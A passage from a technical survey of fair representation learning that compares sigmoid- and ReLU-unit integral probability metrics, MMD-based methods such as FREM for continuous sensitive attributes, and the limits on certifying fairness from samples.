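The method worked almost perfectly on the images of objects, where colour was independent of every other attribute. On Adult, it removed most of the information about gender, but the balanced accuracy of income predictions fell from 81.1% to 68.1%. The income classifier had a gap of only 0.029, so the gap for one task is weak evidence about the worst case.

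For faces, the result depended heavily on the attacker. Logistic regression, which uses only a weighted sum of the coordinates, reached 52.6%, barely better than guessing. A random forest reached 61.7%, a seven-layer network 74.5% and a support vector machine 75.7%. A data owner who tested only with logistic regression would have thought the representation nearly fair. So although MMD is a useful training signal, a small estimate can't replace a bound on total variation or a test with several strong attackers.

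### Removing the difference in means

*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kernel averages without a penalty. It computes random features as Louizos and colleagues did, averages them within each group, and removes the directions along which these averages differ from everyone's features. With two groups, the simplest version removes one direction. The groups' average features are then equal, so every linear head on the cleaned features has the same average score in both groups.

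A nonlinear head can still use other differences, such as in spread along the remaining directions. Further rounds remove differences in covariance and higher moments. Mogharabin and colleagues prove full independence only if the chosen statistics capture every relevant difference between the groups, and they acknowledge that the method equalises only those statistics and can leave other dependence. In practice, the averages are also estimated from a sample.

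On a data set of tweets, the method reduced the largest difference between groups in correct predictions for any class from 25.6 to 16.7 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 80.1% to 79.2%. On hospital records, when the encoder and head were trained together, it narrowed a combined fairness gap for race from 23.2 to 15.4 points without changing accuracy. But with a new linear head trained on the cleaned features, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 80.6% and the race gap was 22.5 points, almost as large as without the method. This is a concern for data owners who publish a representation, because other people will train the heads.

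## Metrics built from a single sigmoid or ReLU unit

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no search for the best discriminator, but it can miss differences if the kernel is badly chosen. A neural network discriminator can detect more kinds of difference, but its training may fail. As a compromise, two integral probability metrics (IPMs) use a single neural network unit as the discriminator. The unit has one weight per coordinate of the representation, plus one offset, so there are few parameters to search over.

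### Large and small discriminator classes

*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) explains that, for image generators, the class of discriminators must be large enough that a small IPM means the distributions are close, but small enough that the IPM computed from a sample stays near the true one.

Hölder classes have a smoothness parameter β (beta) that controls their size, with a larger β leaving fewer functions. With β = 1, the class holds bounded functions of slope at most 1, much like the class for Wasserstein distance. With β = 2.5, each function must have two bounded derivatives, and the second derivative may differ between two points by at most the square root of the distance between them. The resulting Hölder metric has no closed formula, so one trains a network to approximate the best discriminator. Park and colleagues point out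 that it is hard to know which network to use.

In their simulations, the task was to estimate the effect of a treatment that had no effect. Each method reweighted the untreated people until their four attributes resembled those of the treated people, using a different IPM to measure the resemblance. The table gives the typical (root mean squared) error over 1,000 simulated data sets.

| Measure | 200 people | 1,000 people |
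|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance (network) | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Hölder metric, one hidden layer | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| Hölder metric, two hidden layers | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| Single sigmoid unit | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Single ReLU unit | 4.0 | 2.1 |

The network with two hidden layers had the largest errors, and more data didn't reduce them. In a second simulation its errors were only 4.6 and 4.7, but again they didn't fall with more data. Park and colleagues attribute the large errors of the Hölder metrics partly to overfitting.

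### The two metrics

Kim and colleagues use the discriminators

v(z) = σ(θ · z + μ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

with any weight vector θ and any offset μ. Each one is a smooth step that rises from 0 to 1 across a flat boundary. The ReLU metric of Park and colleagues uses

v(z) = max(θ · z + μ, 0)

where θ has length 1, μ lies between −1 and 1, and the representations lie within distance 1 of the origin. This function is zero on one side of a flat boundary and rises with slope 1 on the other.

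The sigmoid metric equals the largest gap in positive predictions that a linear classifier (a linear head with a cut-off) can produce. It is at least this large because a steep sigmoid is almost a cut-off, and it is no larger because every sigmoid is an average of cut-offs at different thresholds.

The ReLU metric never exceeds Wasserstein distance, because its discriminators have slope at most 1. Suppose three women have the representations 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three men have 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Both groups average 0.333.

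| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.667 |
| Sigmoid metric | 0.333 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.067 |
| ReLU metric | 0.033 |

Each one-unit metric gives half the value that the larger class gives. The women have both the lowest and the highest value, so the best discriminator has to treat the two ends alike and the middle differently. A single unit is monotonic, so it can use only one end.

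If the encoder multiplies its output by 0.1, the sigmoid metric stays the same, because larger weights in the sigmoid unit make up for the change. The ReLU metric falls to a tenth of its value, so an encoder can lower it by shrinking its output, as it can with Wasserstein distance. For example, if the encoder maps everyone in group 0 to 0.499 and everyone in group 1 to 0.501, the sigmoid metric is 1 and the ReLU metric is 0.002.

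The exact sigmoid metric gives no gradient in the two-point example because it is 1 at every distance. In practice, the sigmoid unit takes only a few training steps per encoder update, so it stays less steep than a cut-off and gives the encoder a gradient. The ReLU metric equals the distance between the two points, so its slope is 1, like that of Wasserstein distance.

### Why zero means equal

It may seem surprising that such small classes can detect every possible difference. The argument for the sigmoid has three steps:

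1. Choose a direction a and a threshold t, and make the sigmoid steeper and steeper. Its average in each group approaches the share of people with a · Z above t.
2. If the metric is zero, these shares are equal in both groups for every direction and every threshold. So every projection of the representation onto a line has the same distribution in both groups.
3. The projections onto all lines together determine a distribution, so P₀ and P₁ are equal.

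For the ReLU, only the first step changes. If two ReLU units have the same direction and their boundaries are a small distance δ apart, their difference divided by δ is a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 over that distance. The ramp approaches a cut-off as δ shrinks.

Zhang and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different argument. If the groups have the same average output for every unit, they also have the same average for every weighted sum of units. Such sums are networks with one hidden layer, which can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. They prefer ReLU units because scaling a ReLU's weights and offset only scales its output, so limiting the weights doesn't restrict the function's shape, whereas a sigmoid with limited weights can't become steep.

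However, training makes the metric small, not zero, and Zhang and colleagues warn that such a metric can be small even when the distributions are very different. Suppose 100 women have the representations 0, 0.01, 0.02, up to 0.99, and 100 men have values 0.005 higher. The sigmoid metric is 0.01 and the ReLU metric is 0.005, yet a head that uses the third decimal place can distinguish women from men every time. No bound based on these metrics can hold for all heads, so each theorem has to restrict the heads it covers.

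### Guarantees from the sigmoid metric

Linear heads have the strongest guarantee. Kim and colleagues prove that, for any linear head and any threshold, the gap in positive predictions is at most a constant times the sigmoid metric. By the interpretation above, that constant is 1. Wasserstein distance and MMD do not give this guarantee for thresholded predictions.

Their other two theorems cover nonlinear heads, but only for the gap in average score (or in the average of a fixed power of the score). One is for heads that a network with a single hidden layer approximates well. Formally, the head is a mixture of waves, with limits on the total strength of the waves and on their strength weighted by frequency. The theorem says

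gap ≤ c · (sigmoid metric)^(1/3)

If c were 1, a metric of 0.001 would allow a gap of 0.1. The proof approximates the head with a sum of n sigmoid units, and the approximation error shrinks like 1/√n. The units contribute at most n times the metric to the gap, up to a constant. Choosing n to balance these two terms gives the power 1/3.

Kim and colleagues say that this power may not be tight, and in fact it can be 1. Each wave depends on only one projection of Z, so its gap is at most the metric times the total amount it rises and falls over the range of the data. Adding these bounds over all the waves gives a bound proportional to the metric itself.

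The remaining theorem covers very smooth heads, which have infinitely many derivatives that don't grow too fast. These include functions of bounded norm in the space of a Gaussian kernel. Here

gap ≤ c · (sigmoid metric)

so a small sigmoid metric also implies a small MMD with that kernel. The theorem states only that c exists. The constant in the proof contains a factor of 2^m for a representation with m coordinates, which is more than 10¹⁸ for the 60 coordinates used on the Adult data. The best possible constant may be far smaller, but the theorem can't turn a measured value into a numerical limit on the gap.

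### Guarantees from the ReLU metric

Park and colleagues bound the gap in average score for heads in a Hölder class. For d coordinates and smoothness β:

- if β > (d + 3)/2, the gap is at most c · (ReLU metric)
- if β < (d + 3)/2, the gap is at most c · (ReLU metric)^(2β/(d + 3))

The constant c depends on d and β, and again the theorem doesn't give its value. The proof approximates the head with a weighted sum of ReLU units. For a smooth head, a limited total weight M is enough, and the gap is then at most M times the metric. For a rougher head, the total weight grows as the approximation improves, so the proof has to balance the approximation error against the weight.

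With d = 40 and β = 1, the exponent is 2/43, or about 0.047. The table shows how the guarantee weakens as coordinates are added. The last column assumes c = 1 and a ReLU metric of 0.001.

| Coordinates d | Smoothness needed for exponent 1 | Exponent at β = 1 | Gap allowed at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | above 3 | 0.333 | 0.10 |
| 8 | above 5.5 | 0.182 | 0.28 |
| 40 | above 21.5 | 0.047 | 0.73 |
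| 60 | above 31.5 | 0.032 | 0.80 |

The ReLU metric would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁸ to guarantee a gap of at most 0.05 with 40 coordinates and β = 1. So the theorem guarantees practically nothing at realistic dimensions for heads known only to have a limited slope.

Park and colleagues also state the result for the average of φ(f(Z)) with any Lipschitz function φ. Their proof assumes that the gap in average φ(f) is at most a constant times the gap in average f, which isn't true in general. If one group's scores are 0 and 1 in equal numbers and the other's are all 0.5, the average scores are equal, but the average squared scores are 0.5 and 0.25. The bound holds for average scores, and for other φ only if φ(f) is smooth enough.

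A more usable guarantee follows from *Integral Probability Metrics Meet Neural Networks* (Paik, Celentano and colleagues, 2023), which studies a two-sample test built on the same kind of unit. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, let B be the sum, over all hidden units, of the length of the unit's weight vector times the size of its output weight. The paper proves that among all networks with B at most 1, however wide, a single unit attains the largest difference between the groups. This is because a network's difference is a weighted sum of its units' differences, so it can't exceed B times the largest of them. If the ReLU metric is 0.01, a head with B = 5 therefore has a gap of at most 0.05 in average score. The bound has no unknown constant and doesn't depend on dimension, but the data owner has to know B. It applies to the network's raw output, before any logistic function turns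 it into a probability, and it doesn't cover cut-offs.

### How many people an estimate needs

Park and colleagues prove that the error of the estimated ReLU metric shrinks like n^(−1/2) for n people from each group, whatever the dimension. This holds because the weights and the representations both have length at most 1. The constants in the proof are large, though. With 10,000 people from each group, the bound guarantees that the estimate is within about 0.22 of the true value with 95% confidence. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.02 at the same confidence would require more than a million people from each group.

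The exponent in the guarantee also depends on the dimension d. For heads with β = 1, an error of n^(−1/2) in the metric becomes n^(−1/(d + 3)) in the bound on the gap, which is slightly slower than the n^(−1/d) rate for Wasserstein distance. The ReLU metric is easy to estimate because it is defined over fewer functions, but a guarantee that covers functions outside that set again converges slowly when d is large.

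The sigmoid metric has no such limit on its weights, so its sampling error grows with the dimension. With 60 coordinates, a flat boundary can perfectly separate almost any 61 people, however they are split into two groups. In a batch that small, the exact sigmoid metric would be 1 even if the two groups had the same distribution. Larger batches help, as does carrying the unit over between batches instead of refitting it each time.

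Both metrics do well when the groups differ along a single direction. In the earlier example of two Gaussian groups whose centres differ in only one coordinate, MMD shrank as the number of coordinates rose, but the true sigmoid metric stays at 0.383. Paik and colleagues expect their test to be especially sensitive to such differences because it too uses the direction in which the groups differ most, instead of averaging over all directions.

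### Finding the best unit

Finding the best unit is still an optimisation problem with many local maxima. A ReLU unit can also start with its boundary in a place where every person gets the value 0, and then it has no gradient and never moves. Park and colleagues deal with this by training many units at once:

1. Draw K random starting values for the weights and offset. They used K = 100.
2. For each unit, compute the difference between its averages in the two groups, and take a gradient step that increases the square of that difference.
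3. Rescale each weight vector to length 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the largest difference among the K units.

When the encoder is updated, a ReLU unit pushes the two groups' representations in opposite directions along θ, but only moves those on the active side of its boundary. The next update may use a different unit, so the encoder removes one detectable difference at a time.

Paik and colleagues instead train a network of ten units from three random starts and keep the best value. They find that the extra units make the search more stable, even though one unit would be enough in theory. They also note that no gradient method is guaranteed to find the maximum. This is acceptable in a statistical test, because the test applies the same imperfect search to data with shuffled group labels, but not in a fairness guarantee, because a search that misses the maximum gives a value that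 is too low.

### The sigmoid metric against LAFTR

Kim and colleagues compared their method mainly with LAFTR, the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues. Removing the hidden layer from LAFTR's adversary turns its measure into the sigmoid metric, so the comparison largely tests whether the hidden layer helps.

The experiments used Adult, COMPAS (6,172 criminal records, with race as the sensitive attribute and reoffending within two years as the label) and Health (71,434 patients, with age above or below 70 as the sensitive attribute and a measure of mortality risk as the label). The encoders had one layer and produced 60, 8 and 40 coordinates respectively. In one set of tests, the encoder and head trained together to predict the label. In the other, the encoder trained only to reconstruct the data, and five kinds of head, ranging from a linear one to a network with two hidden layers,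 then trained on the frozen representation. All results are averages over five runs.

When the encoder and head were trained together, the sigmoid method traded off accuracy and fairness at least as well as LAFTR, and about as well as two methods that constrain the predictions directly. With frozen encoders, its advantage was clearest on COMPAS, where it led by a wide margin with all five heads.

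The frozen Health encoder was also used for five new tasks, each predicting whether a patient had made a claim for a certain group of medical conditions. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel made the predictions from the encoder's output. Each cell gives the accuracy and the gap in positive predictions.

| Condition code | No fairness penalty | LAFTR | Sigmoid metric |
|---|---|---|---|
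| MSC2A3 | 66.5%, 0.110 | 64.2%, 0.103 | 64.6%, 0.055 |
| METAB3 | 66.9%, 0.093 | 66.2%, 0.091 | 66.4%, 0.084 |
| ARTHSPIN | 69.5%, 0.062 | 69.0%, 0.047 | 69.2%, 0.036 |
| NEUMENT | 75.9%, 0.302 | 73.0%, 0.170 | 72.8%, 0.138 |
| RESPR4 | 73.0%, 0.011 | 72.7%, 0.009 | 72.7%, 0.003 |

The sigmoid method had a smaller gap than LAFTR in every comparison, at nearly the same accuracy. For MSC2A3 its gap was just over half of LAFTR's, while for METAB3 neither method reduced the gap much. The representation was still far from perfectly fair, with a gap of 0.138 for NEUMENT.

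The results were similar on two other data sets, this time using a head with one hidden layer of sigmoid units. ACSIncome is a newer income data set, and Toxicity contains online comments, which the language model BERT first turned into vectors.

| Data | No fairness penalty | LAFTR | Sigmoid metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 71.6%, 0.135 | 69.4%, 0.027 | 69.5%, 0.017 |
| Toxicity | 80.2%, 0.042 | 79.0%, 0.021 | 79.0%, 0.013 |

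The simpler adversary was also more stable. On Adult, Kim and colleagues tried two optimisers with two learning rates each. With the Adam optimiser, changing the learning rate changed LAFTR's results a lot but hardly affected the sigmoid method's. When they varied the fairness weight, LAFTR produced many poor solutions, while the sigmoid method's results changed smoothly. LAFTR also took 17% to 21% longer to train. In a smaller test on Adult, the sigmoid method was more stable than the MMD-based Variational Fair Autoencoder and gave better results.

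These experiments support using a simple adversary for training. They are weaker evidence about the worst case, because every head in them was trained to predict an ordinary label. A head trained to predict gender or age might detect differences that a single unit misses, such as one group being more spread out than the other.

### The ReLU metric against four others

Park and colleagues compared the ReLU metric with the sigmoid metric, MMD-B-Fair, LAFTR and a Hölder metric whose discriminator was a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. They used the Adult, Dutch and Crime datasets. Dutch has 60,420 census records, with gender as the sensitive attribute and a high-level occupation as the label. Crime has 1,994 communities, split by their share of Black residents, with a high or low crime rate as the label. They trained the encoder and head together for 200 passes through the data, on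 each of five random splits into training and test sets. Both the ReLU and sigmoid metrics used 100 random starts, so they were compared on equal terms.

The ReLU metric did at least about as well as the others on all three data sets, with linear heads and with both kinds of one-layer network. It did best on Crime, but Park and colleagues say the margins were not large. Each Crime test set had only 200 communities. If half of them belong to each group and about half get a positive prediction, the gap in a single split has a standard error of about 0.07, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better. The clearest difference was that MMD-B-Fair couldn't bring the gap below a certain level.

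The results give little reason to prefer either unit on performance alone. The sigmoid metric does not depend on the scale of the representation and covers linear heads with any cut-off. The ReLU metric has a gradient even when the groups are far apart, and its sampling error doesn't grow with the dimension. However, one has to stop the encoder from simply shrinking its output.

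## Sensitive attributes that are continuous, such as age

All the estimates so far used a sample of representations from each group. If the sensitive attribute S is age measured to the day, or the share of Black residents in a community, the data rarely contain more than one representation Z for any value of S, so there is no sample for each value from which to compute the estimates. We can instead use representations with similar values of S, but this works only for some dissimilarity measures.

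### The generalised parity gap

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Demographic Parity for Group Fairness*, extended the demographic parity gap to continuous attributes. Their generalised parity gap of a head f is

GDP(f) = E_S | E[f(Z) | S] − E[f(Z)] |

The measure takes the absolute difference between the average score at each age and the overall average score, then averages it over the population. With two groups, this equals 2π(1 − π) times the ordinary gap between their average scores, where π is the share of group 1. It is therefore half the ordinary gap when the groups are equally large, and it never exceeds ½ for scores between 0 and 1.

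The generalised gap is an average, so it can hide harm to a small group. If 2% of people are over 80 and a head scores them 0.5 lower than everyone else, the gap is only 0.02. The gap also compares only average scores, and as *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) notes, equal means leave the rest of the prediction distribution unconstrained.

### Sorting people into bins

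The simplest approach is to split people at the median age and treat the halves as two groups, but this misses differences within each half. Suppose a head's average scores in four equally common age bands, from youngest to oldest, are 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.6. Both halves average 0.4, so the ordinary gap is zero, while the generalised gap is 0.2.

Narrower bins reveal such differences but contain fewer people. Jiang and colleagues compared bins with kernel smoothing, which averages over everyone but gives more weight to people of similar age. They proved that, for a fixed model and the best choice of width, the mean squared error of the estimated generalised gap shrinks like n^(−2/3) with bins and n^(−4/5) with smoothing, where n is the number of people in the sample. Halving the root mean squared error therefore takes 8 times as much data with bins and 5.7 times as much with smoothing.

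### The expected IPM

A small generalised gap for one head says little about the next head. To cover many heads at once, Kong and colleagues average an integral probability metric (IPM) over the attribute:

EIPM(Z; S) = E_S [ IPM(P_{Z|S}, P_Z) ]

Here P_{Z|S} is the distribution of Z among people with a given value of S, and P_Z is the distribution of Z among everyone. If the class of discriminators is rich enough to tell any two distributions apart, an expected IPM of zero means every bounded head has a generalised gap of zero. If the expected IPM is small but not zero, it is an upper bound on the generalised gap of any head in the discriminator class.

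Many of the earlier bounds for other heads also carry over. Suppose a head's gap between two distributions is at most ξ(IPM) for some increasing concave function ξ. Its generalised gap is then at most ξ(EIPM), because the average of a concave function never exceeds the function of the average. For Wasserstein distance and a head of slope L, the bound is L times the expected distance.

### Weighting people by age

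To estimate the expected IPM from n people, Kong and colleagues take each person i in turn:

1. Leave person i out and give every other person j a weight w(j; i) that is larger the closer their attribute is to person i's. With a Gaussian kernel, the weight is proportional to exp(−(Sⱼ − Sᵢ)²/(2γ²)), where γ is the bandwidth. The weights sum to 1.
2. For a discriminator v, compute the weighted average of v(Zⱼ), which estimates its average at person i's age, and the unweighted average, which estimates its average over everybody.
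3. Find the discriminator for which these two averages differ most. The difference is the estimated IPM at person i's age.

The mean of these n values is the estimate. Nothing in it requires two people of the same age or a density for Z.

### Why the same weights fail for KL divergence

The weighted and unweighted samples contain the same points and differ only in the probability they give to each. KL divergence compares probabilities point by point, so its value at person i's age is

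Σⱼ w(j; i) ln( (n − 1) w(j; i) )

which does not contain Z at all.

In an example with three people aged 30, 40 and 60, the bandwidth is 10 years. When one person is left out, each of the other two has a probability of ½ in the unweighted sample.

| Person left out | Weight on age 30 | Weight on age 40 | Weight on age 60 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 30 | – | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Age 40 | 0.82 | – | 0.18 | 0.22 |
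| Age 60 | 0.08 | 0.92 | – | 0.42 |

If the encoder maps the three people to 0, 1 and 3, so that Z reveals age exactly, the average KL divergence is 0.42. If it moves them to 0, 0.1 and 0.3, the value is still 0.42. It changes only if two people land on exactly the same point, so the encoder gets no gradient. KL divergence is finite here, unlike with raw samples from two separate groups, but it is equally useless for training. With maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the same move lowers the estimate from 0.49 to 0.08.

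Jensen-Shannon divergence and total variation fail in the same way. Total variation is an IPM, but its discriminators can take any value at any point, so the best discriminator depends only on which people have a weight above 1/(n − 1). The method works only if the discriminators must give similar values to nearby representations.

### MMD and the FREM algorithm

Wasserstein distance and the sigmoid metric meet that condition, but step 3 would then require a separate maximisation for each person. Kong and colleagues trained on Adult in batches of 1,024, which would mean 1,024 searches per training step. MMD needs none, because its best discriminator has a formula. Let

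Aᵢⱼ = w(j; i) − 1/(n − 1)

be the difference between person j's weighted and unweighted probabilities. Then

EIPM ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ √( Σⱼ Σₖ Aᵢⱼ Aᵢₖ κ(Zⱼ, Zₖ) )

where κ is the kernel on representations, and j and k run over everybody except i.

The resulting training method is called FREM (Fair Representation using EIPM with MMD). Each step encodes a batch, uses the attributes to compute the weights and the representations to compute the similarities, and adds λ times the estimate to the task loss. One update then trains the encoder and the head together, with no adversary. A variant for equal opportunity, which requires parity only among people with a positive label, applies the same formula to those people.

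The printed PyTorch-style code omits the square root that appears in the formula and the main algorithm, so anyone who copies the code minimises the average squared MMD. The experiments also fix the kernel width at 1, so an encoder can lower the penalty by shrinking its output, as it can with two groups.

### The error of the estimate

Kong and colleagues proved that, with high probability in large samples, the error is at most a constant times

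γ² + (ln n / √(nγ)) · √(1 + ln N)

where N is the number of functions needed to approximate every discriminator to within a small tolerance. The first term comes from treating people of slightly different ages as if they were the same age. The second is sampling noise, since only about nγ people have much weight at any one age. A wider bandwidth increases the first term and reduces the second. The best choice is γ of order n^(−1/5), which gives an error of order n^(−2/5), apart from logarithms and the size of the discriminator class. This matches the rate that Jiang and colleagues found for a single model.

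The dimension of Z doesn't change the power of n because the smoothing applies only to S, which is a single number, and Z enters only through averages of v(Z). With a richer discriminator class, the dimension can still matter through N, which grows very fast with the number of coordinates for functions of limited slope. This is a second reason to prefer MMD.

The theorem assumes that no part of the attribute's range is nearly empty and that the distribution of the data changes smoothly with S. The first assumption is less plausible for ages above 80, because few people are that old. A second theorem covers the encoder that training selects, but adds a term for the variety of possible encoders. Neither theorem gives the value of the constant, so neither can turn a measured value into a numerical guarantee.

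### Smoothing against binning in simulations

In the first simulation, S is a standard normal variable and X has two coordinates. One has a correlation of 0.4 with S, and the other is unrelated to it. The representation is a weighted sum of the two coordinates, so the true expected MMD can be calculated. Kong and colleagues drew 100 data sets of 100 people each. The table shows the typical (root mean squared) error for three encoders that give the correlated coordinate increasing weight.

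| True value | 2 bins | 3 bins | 4 bins | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.06 | 0.034 | 0.045 | 0.062 | 0.058 | 0.028 | 0.018 |
| about 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| about 0.13 | 0.037 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.027 | 0.038 |

Smoothing at its best bandwidth clearly beats binning with any number of bins. But at γ = 0.3 it does worse than two bins for all three encoders, so the advantage depends on choosing the bandwidth well.

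Kong and colleagues were surprised that using more bins increased the bias, and suggest that the nonlinearity of the measure is partly responsible. The bias grows because sampling noise makes distances estimated from small samples too large on average, and with four bins, each bin contains only 25 people. A narrow bandwidth causes the same problem, while a wide one blurs real differences and makes the estimate too low.

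A second simulation varied the number of coordinates and included an estimator that models the density of Z. With ten coordinates, the true value is about 0.05. The density-based estimator's error was at least 0.044, nearly as large as the true value, with either 100 or 300 people. Between 100 and 300 people, the error of smoothing at γ = 0.7 fell from 0.028 to 0.006, and the error of using two bins fell from 0.044 to 0.019.

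### Results on Adult, Crime and Pokec

Kong and colleagues then trained encoders on Adult and on two data sets from the Slovak social network Pokec, with age as the sensitive attribute. They also used the Crime data, this time with the exact share of Black residents as the attribute and the crime rate as the target. For the tabular data, the encoder was a two-layer network with 50 outputs, followed by a linear head.

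The table shows results on Crime at similar prediction errors. Maximal correlation, also called the Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi (HGR) coefficient, is the highest correlation that any function of the prediction can have with any function of S. The methods marked "two bins" split the communities at the mean.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Maximal correlation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
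| No fairness penalty | 0.096 | 0.569 | 0.346 |
| LAFTR, two bins | 0.154 | 0.375 | 0.169 |
| MMD, two bins | 0.149 | 0.128 | 0.053 |
| Sigmoid metric, two bins | 0.168 | 0.131 | 0.053 |
| Adversary that predicts S | 0.149 | 0.384 | 0.226 |
| Penalty on the generalised gap | 0.164 | 0.128 | 0.078 |
| Penalty on maximal correlation | 0.153 | 0.115 | 0.050 |
| FREM | 0.149 | 0.104 | 0.022 |

FREM has the best fairness values, but MMD with two bins comes close on maximal correlation at the same error, and the Crime test sets are small.

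The adversary did much worse than FREM. Jiang and colleagues had given adversaries some theoretical support by proving an upper bound on the generalised gap, but the bound gives no information. It states that when S is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gap is at most the best adversary's average of 1 − |Ŝ − S|, where Ŝ is the adversary's guess of S. That average is always at least ½, because an adversary can guess ½ every time, and the gap can't exceed ½.

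On Adult, FREM also traded off accuracy and the generalised gap better than the other methods. The methods with two bins could not reduce the gap below a certain level. Adding bins improved MMD only up to about ten bins on Adult and three on Crime, and MMD never performed as well as FREM.

FREM also beat methods that penalise the predictions directly, which is surprising because those methods don't have to make the whole representation fair. The penalty on the generalised gap reached a lower training loss than FREM but did worse on test data, so it overfitted. On Pokec, where there was no sign of overfitting, FREM and the direct penalties performed about equally. Part of FREM's lead on tabular data therefore comes from regularisation, not from a better measure of fairness.

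Kong and colleagues checked the representations themselves by estimating the mutual information between Z and S, which was lowest for FREM on Adult and Crime. The scikit-learn function they used scores each coordinate separately, so it can miss information about age that appears only when coordinates are combined. Training new nonlinear heads or attackers on the frozen encoders would have been a stronger test.

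### Measures that need only pairs

Kong and colleagues don't claim that IPMs are optimal. They chose them because they could estimate them, and write that they don't know how to estimate KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence for continuous attributes. But weighting is not the only way to do so. The average of KL(P_{Z|S} ‖ P_Z) over S is exactly the mutual information I(Z; S), which compares real pairs (Z, S) with pairs whose Z and S come from different people. Both kinds of pair are easy to draw even if every age occurs only once, and neural estimators such as MINE need nothing else. By Pinsker's inequality,

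GDP(f) ≤ √( I(Z; S) / 2 )

for every head with scores between 0 and 1, so a mutual information of 0.02 limits the generalised gap to 0.10. This guarantee is broader than FREM's, which covers only smooth heads.

Neural estimates of this kind have the drawback of being lower bounds. The upper bound of Moyer and colleagues avoids that problem and also works without groups, because its decoder can take age as a number, but it requires a noisy encoder. Plain density estimates are a poor substitute in high dimension. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) restricts its direct estimator to discrete variables for that reason, and describes stable estimators for continuous variables as an active research area.

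Maximal correlation can also be estimated from pairs of Z and S alone. Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, proposed it as a fairness penalty, with a differentiable version linked to f-divergences. *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (2019) estimates maximal correlation with neural networks, either directly or through a divergence estimate inspired by MINE. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues, 2020) applies the penalty to representations. If the maximal correlation between Z and S is ρ, the generalised gap of any head is at most ρ times the standard deviation of its scores, and so at most ρ/2 for scores between 0 and 1. But a neural estimate of ρ is again a lower bound.

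The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) avoids the search. *Discovering Fair Representations in the Data Domain* (2018) explains it as an MMD between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. It needs one kernel for Z and one for S, so age can stay continuous. However, the available guarantee is for categories. *FairSplit* (2026) proves that the largest gap between any two groups is at most a constant times √HSIC, and the constant grows as the rarest groups shrink. For G groups of equal size, the constant is √2 · G, which is about 2.8 for two age bands and 14 for ten, so the bound becomes useless as the bands get narrower.

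### Several attributes at once

FREM handles a single continuous attribute. Kong and colleagues suggest that with several attributes, requiring similar representations for every combination of values would be too strict. Smoothing also becomes less accurate, because fewer people are close to each other in every attribute. Under the usual smoothness assumptions, the error with d attributes and n people shrinks at the rate n^(−2/(d + 4)), so with four attributes, halving it takes 16 times as much data.

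Other recent methods go further but have different goals. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* handles continuous attributes with many dimensions, but it equalises only the average prediction of a known model. *FairReweighing* (2025) estimates mutual information for several continuous attributes and reweights the training data. It aims for separation, which allows predictions to vary with age as far as the true outcome does. *Deep Fair Learning* (Shi, Kong and Jiang, 2025) works on representations and supports both continuous and discrete attributes. It uses a penalty to enforce conditional independence between the attributes and the representation.

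## Guarantees from a limited sample

A data owner who promises that no later classifier will have a gap above 0.10 must show that total variation, the largest possible gap, is at most 0.10. The evidence is a sample that was drawn from the same population as future users and was not used to train the encoder. Any such promise has a confidence level. At 95%, the upper bound computed from the sample may be below the true total variation for at most 5% of the samples that could have been drawn.

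### Why continuous representations allow no promise

Suppose Z is a single number between 0 and 1, and divide that range into 10 billion equal cells. In the first case, women and men are both spread evenly over all the cells, so total variation is 0. In the second, women occupy a randomly chosen half of the cells and men occupy the other half. Total variation is then 1, because a head that uses this split can identify everyone's group.

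The data owner samples 1,000 women and 1,000 men. In both worlds, the chance that at least two of them share a cell is about 2 in 10,000. If nobody shares a cell, the sample in both worlds is 2,000 different cells picked at random. A method with 95% confidence can report a value below 1 at most 5% of the time when the groups are completely separate, so it can do so at most 5.02% of the time when they are identical.

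A larger sample doesn't help, because the same argument works with more cells. *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (Hore and Barber, 2026) proves this for every sample size and number of coordinates. If no single value of Z has positive probability in both groups, any valid 95% upper bound on total variation equals 1 at least 95% of the time. Ignoring the data and reporting 1 with probability 95% and 0 otherwise would do as well. A related classical result, given by Devroye and Györfi (2002), is that for any method of estimating a distribution from samples, there is a distribution from which the estimate always stays more than ¼ away in total variation, however large the sample.

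Lower bounds on total variation are much easier to obtain. For any region chosen in advance, a sample gives a good estimate of the difference between the groups' probabilities of falling in it, and total variation is at least as large as that difference. So a sample can be used to show that a representation is unfair, but not that it is fair.

An encoder that does not take S as an input is unlikely to produce such a split by accident. But an encoder that takes S as an input could use a secret code to store the group in the tenth decimal place, and a guarantee about every classifier has to cover one built by a vendor who knows the code. To guarantee anything, the data owner has to assume something about the data, as Balunović and colleagues do when they treat their density estimates as correct, or restrict the encoder or the downstream classifiers.

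### Encoders with finitely many outputs

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) restricts the encoder to k possible outputs, called cells. If k is small enough, each cell contains many people, and the data owner can count how many belong to each group.

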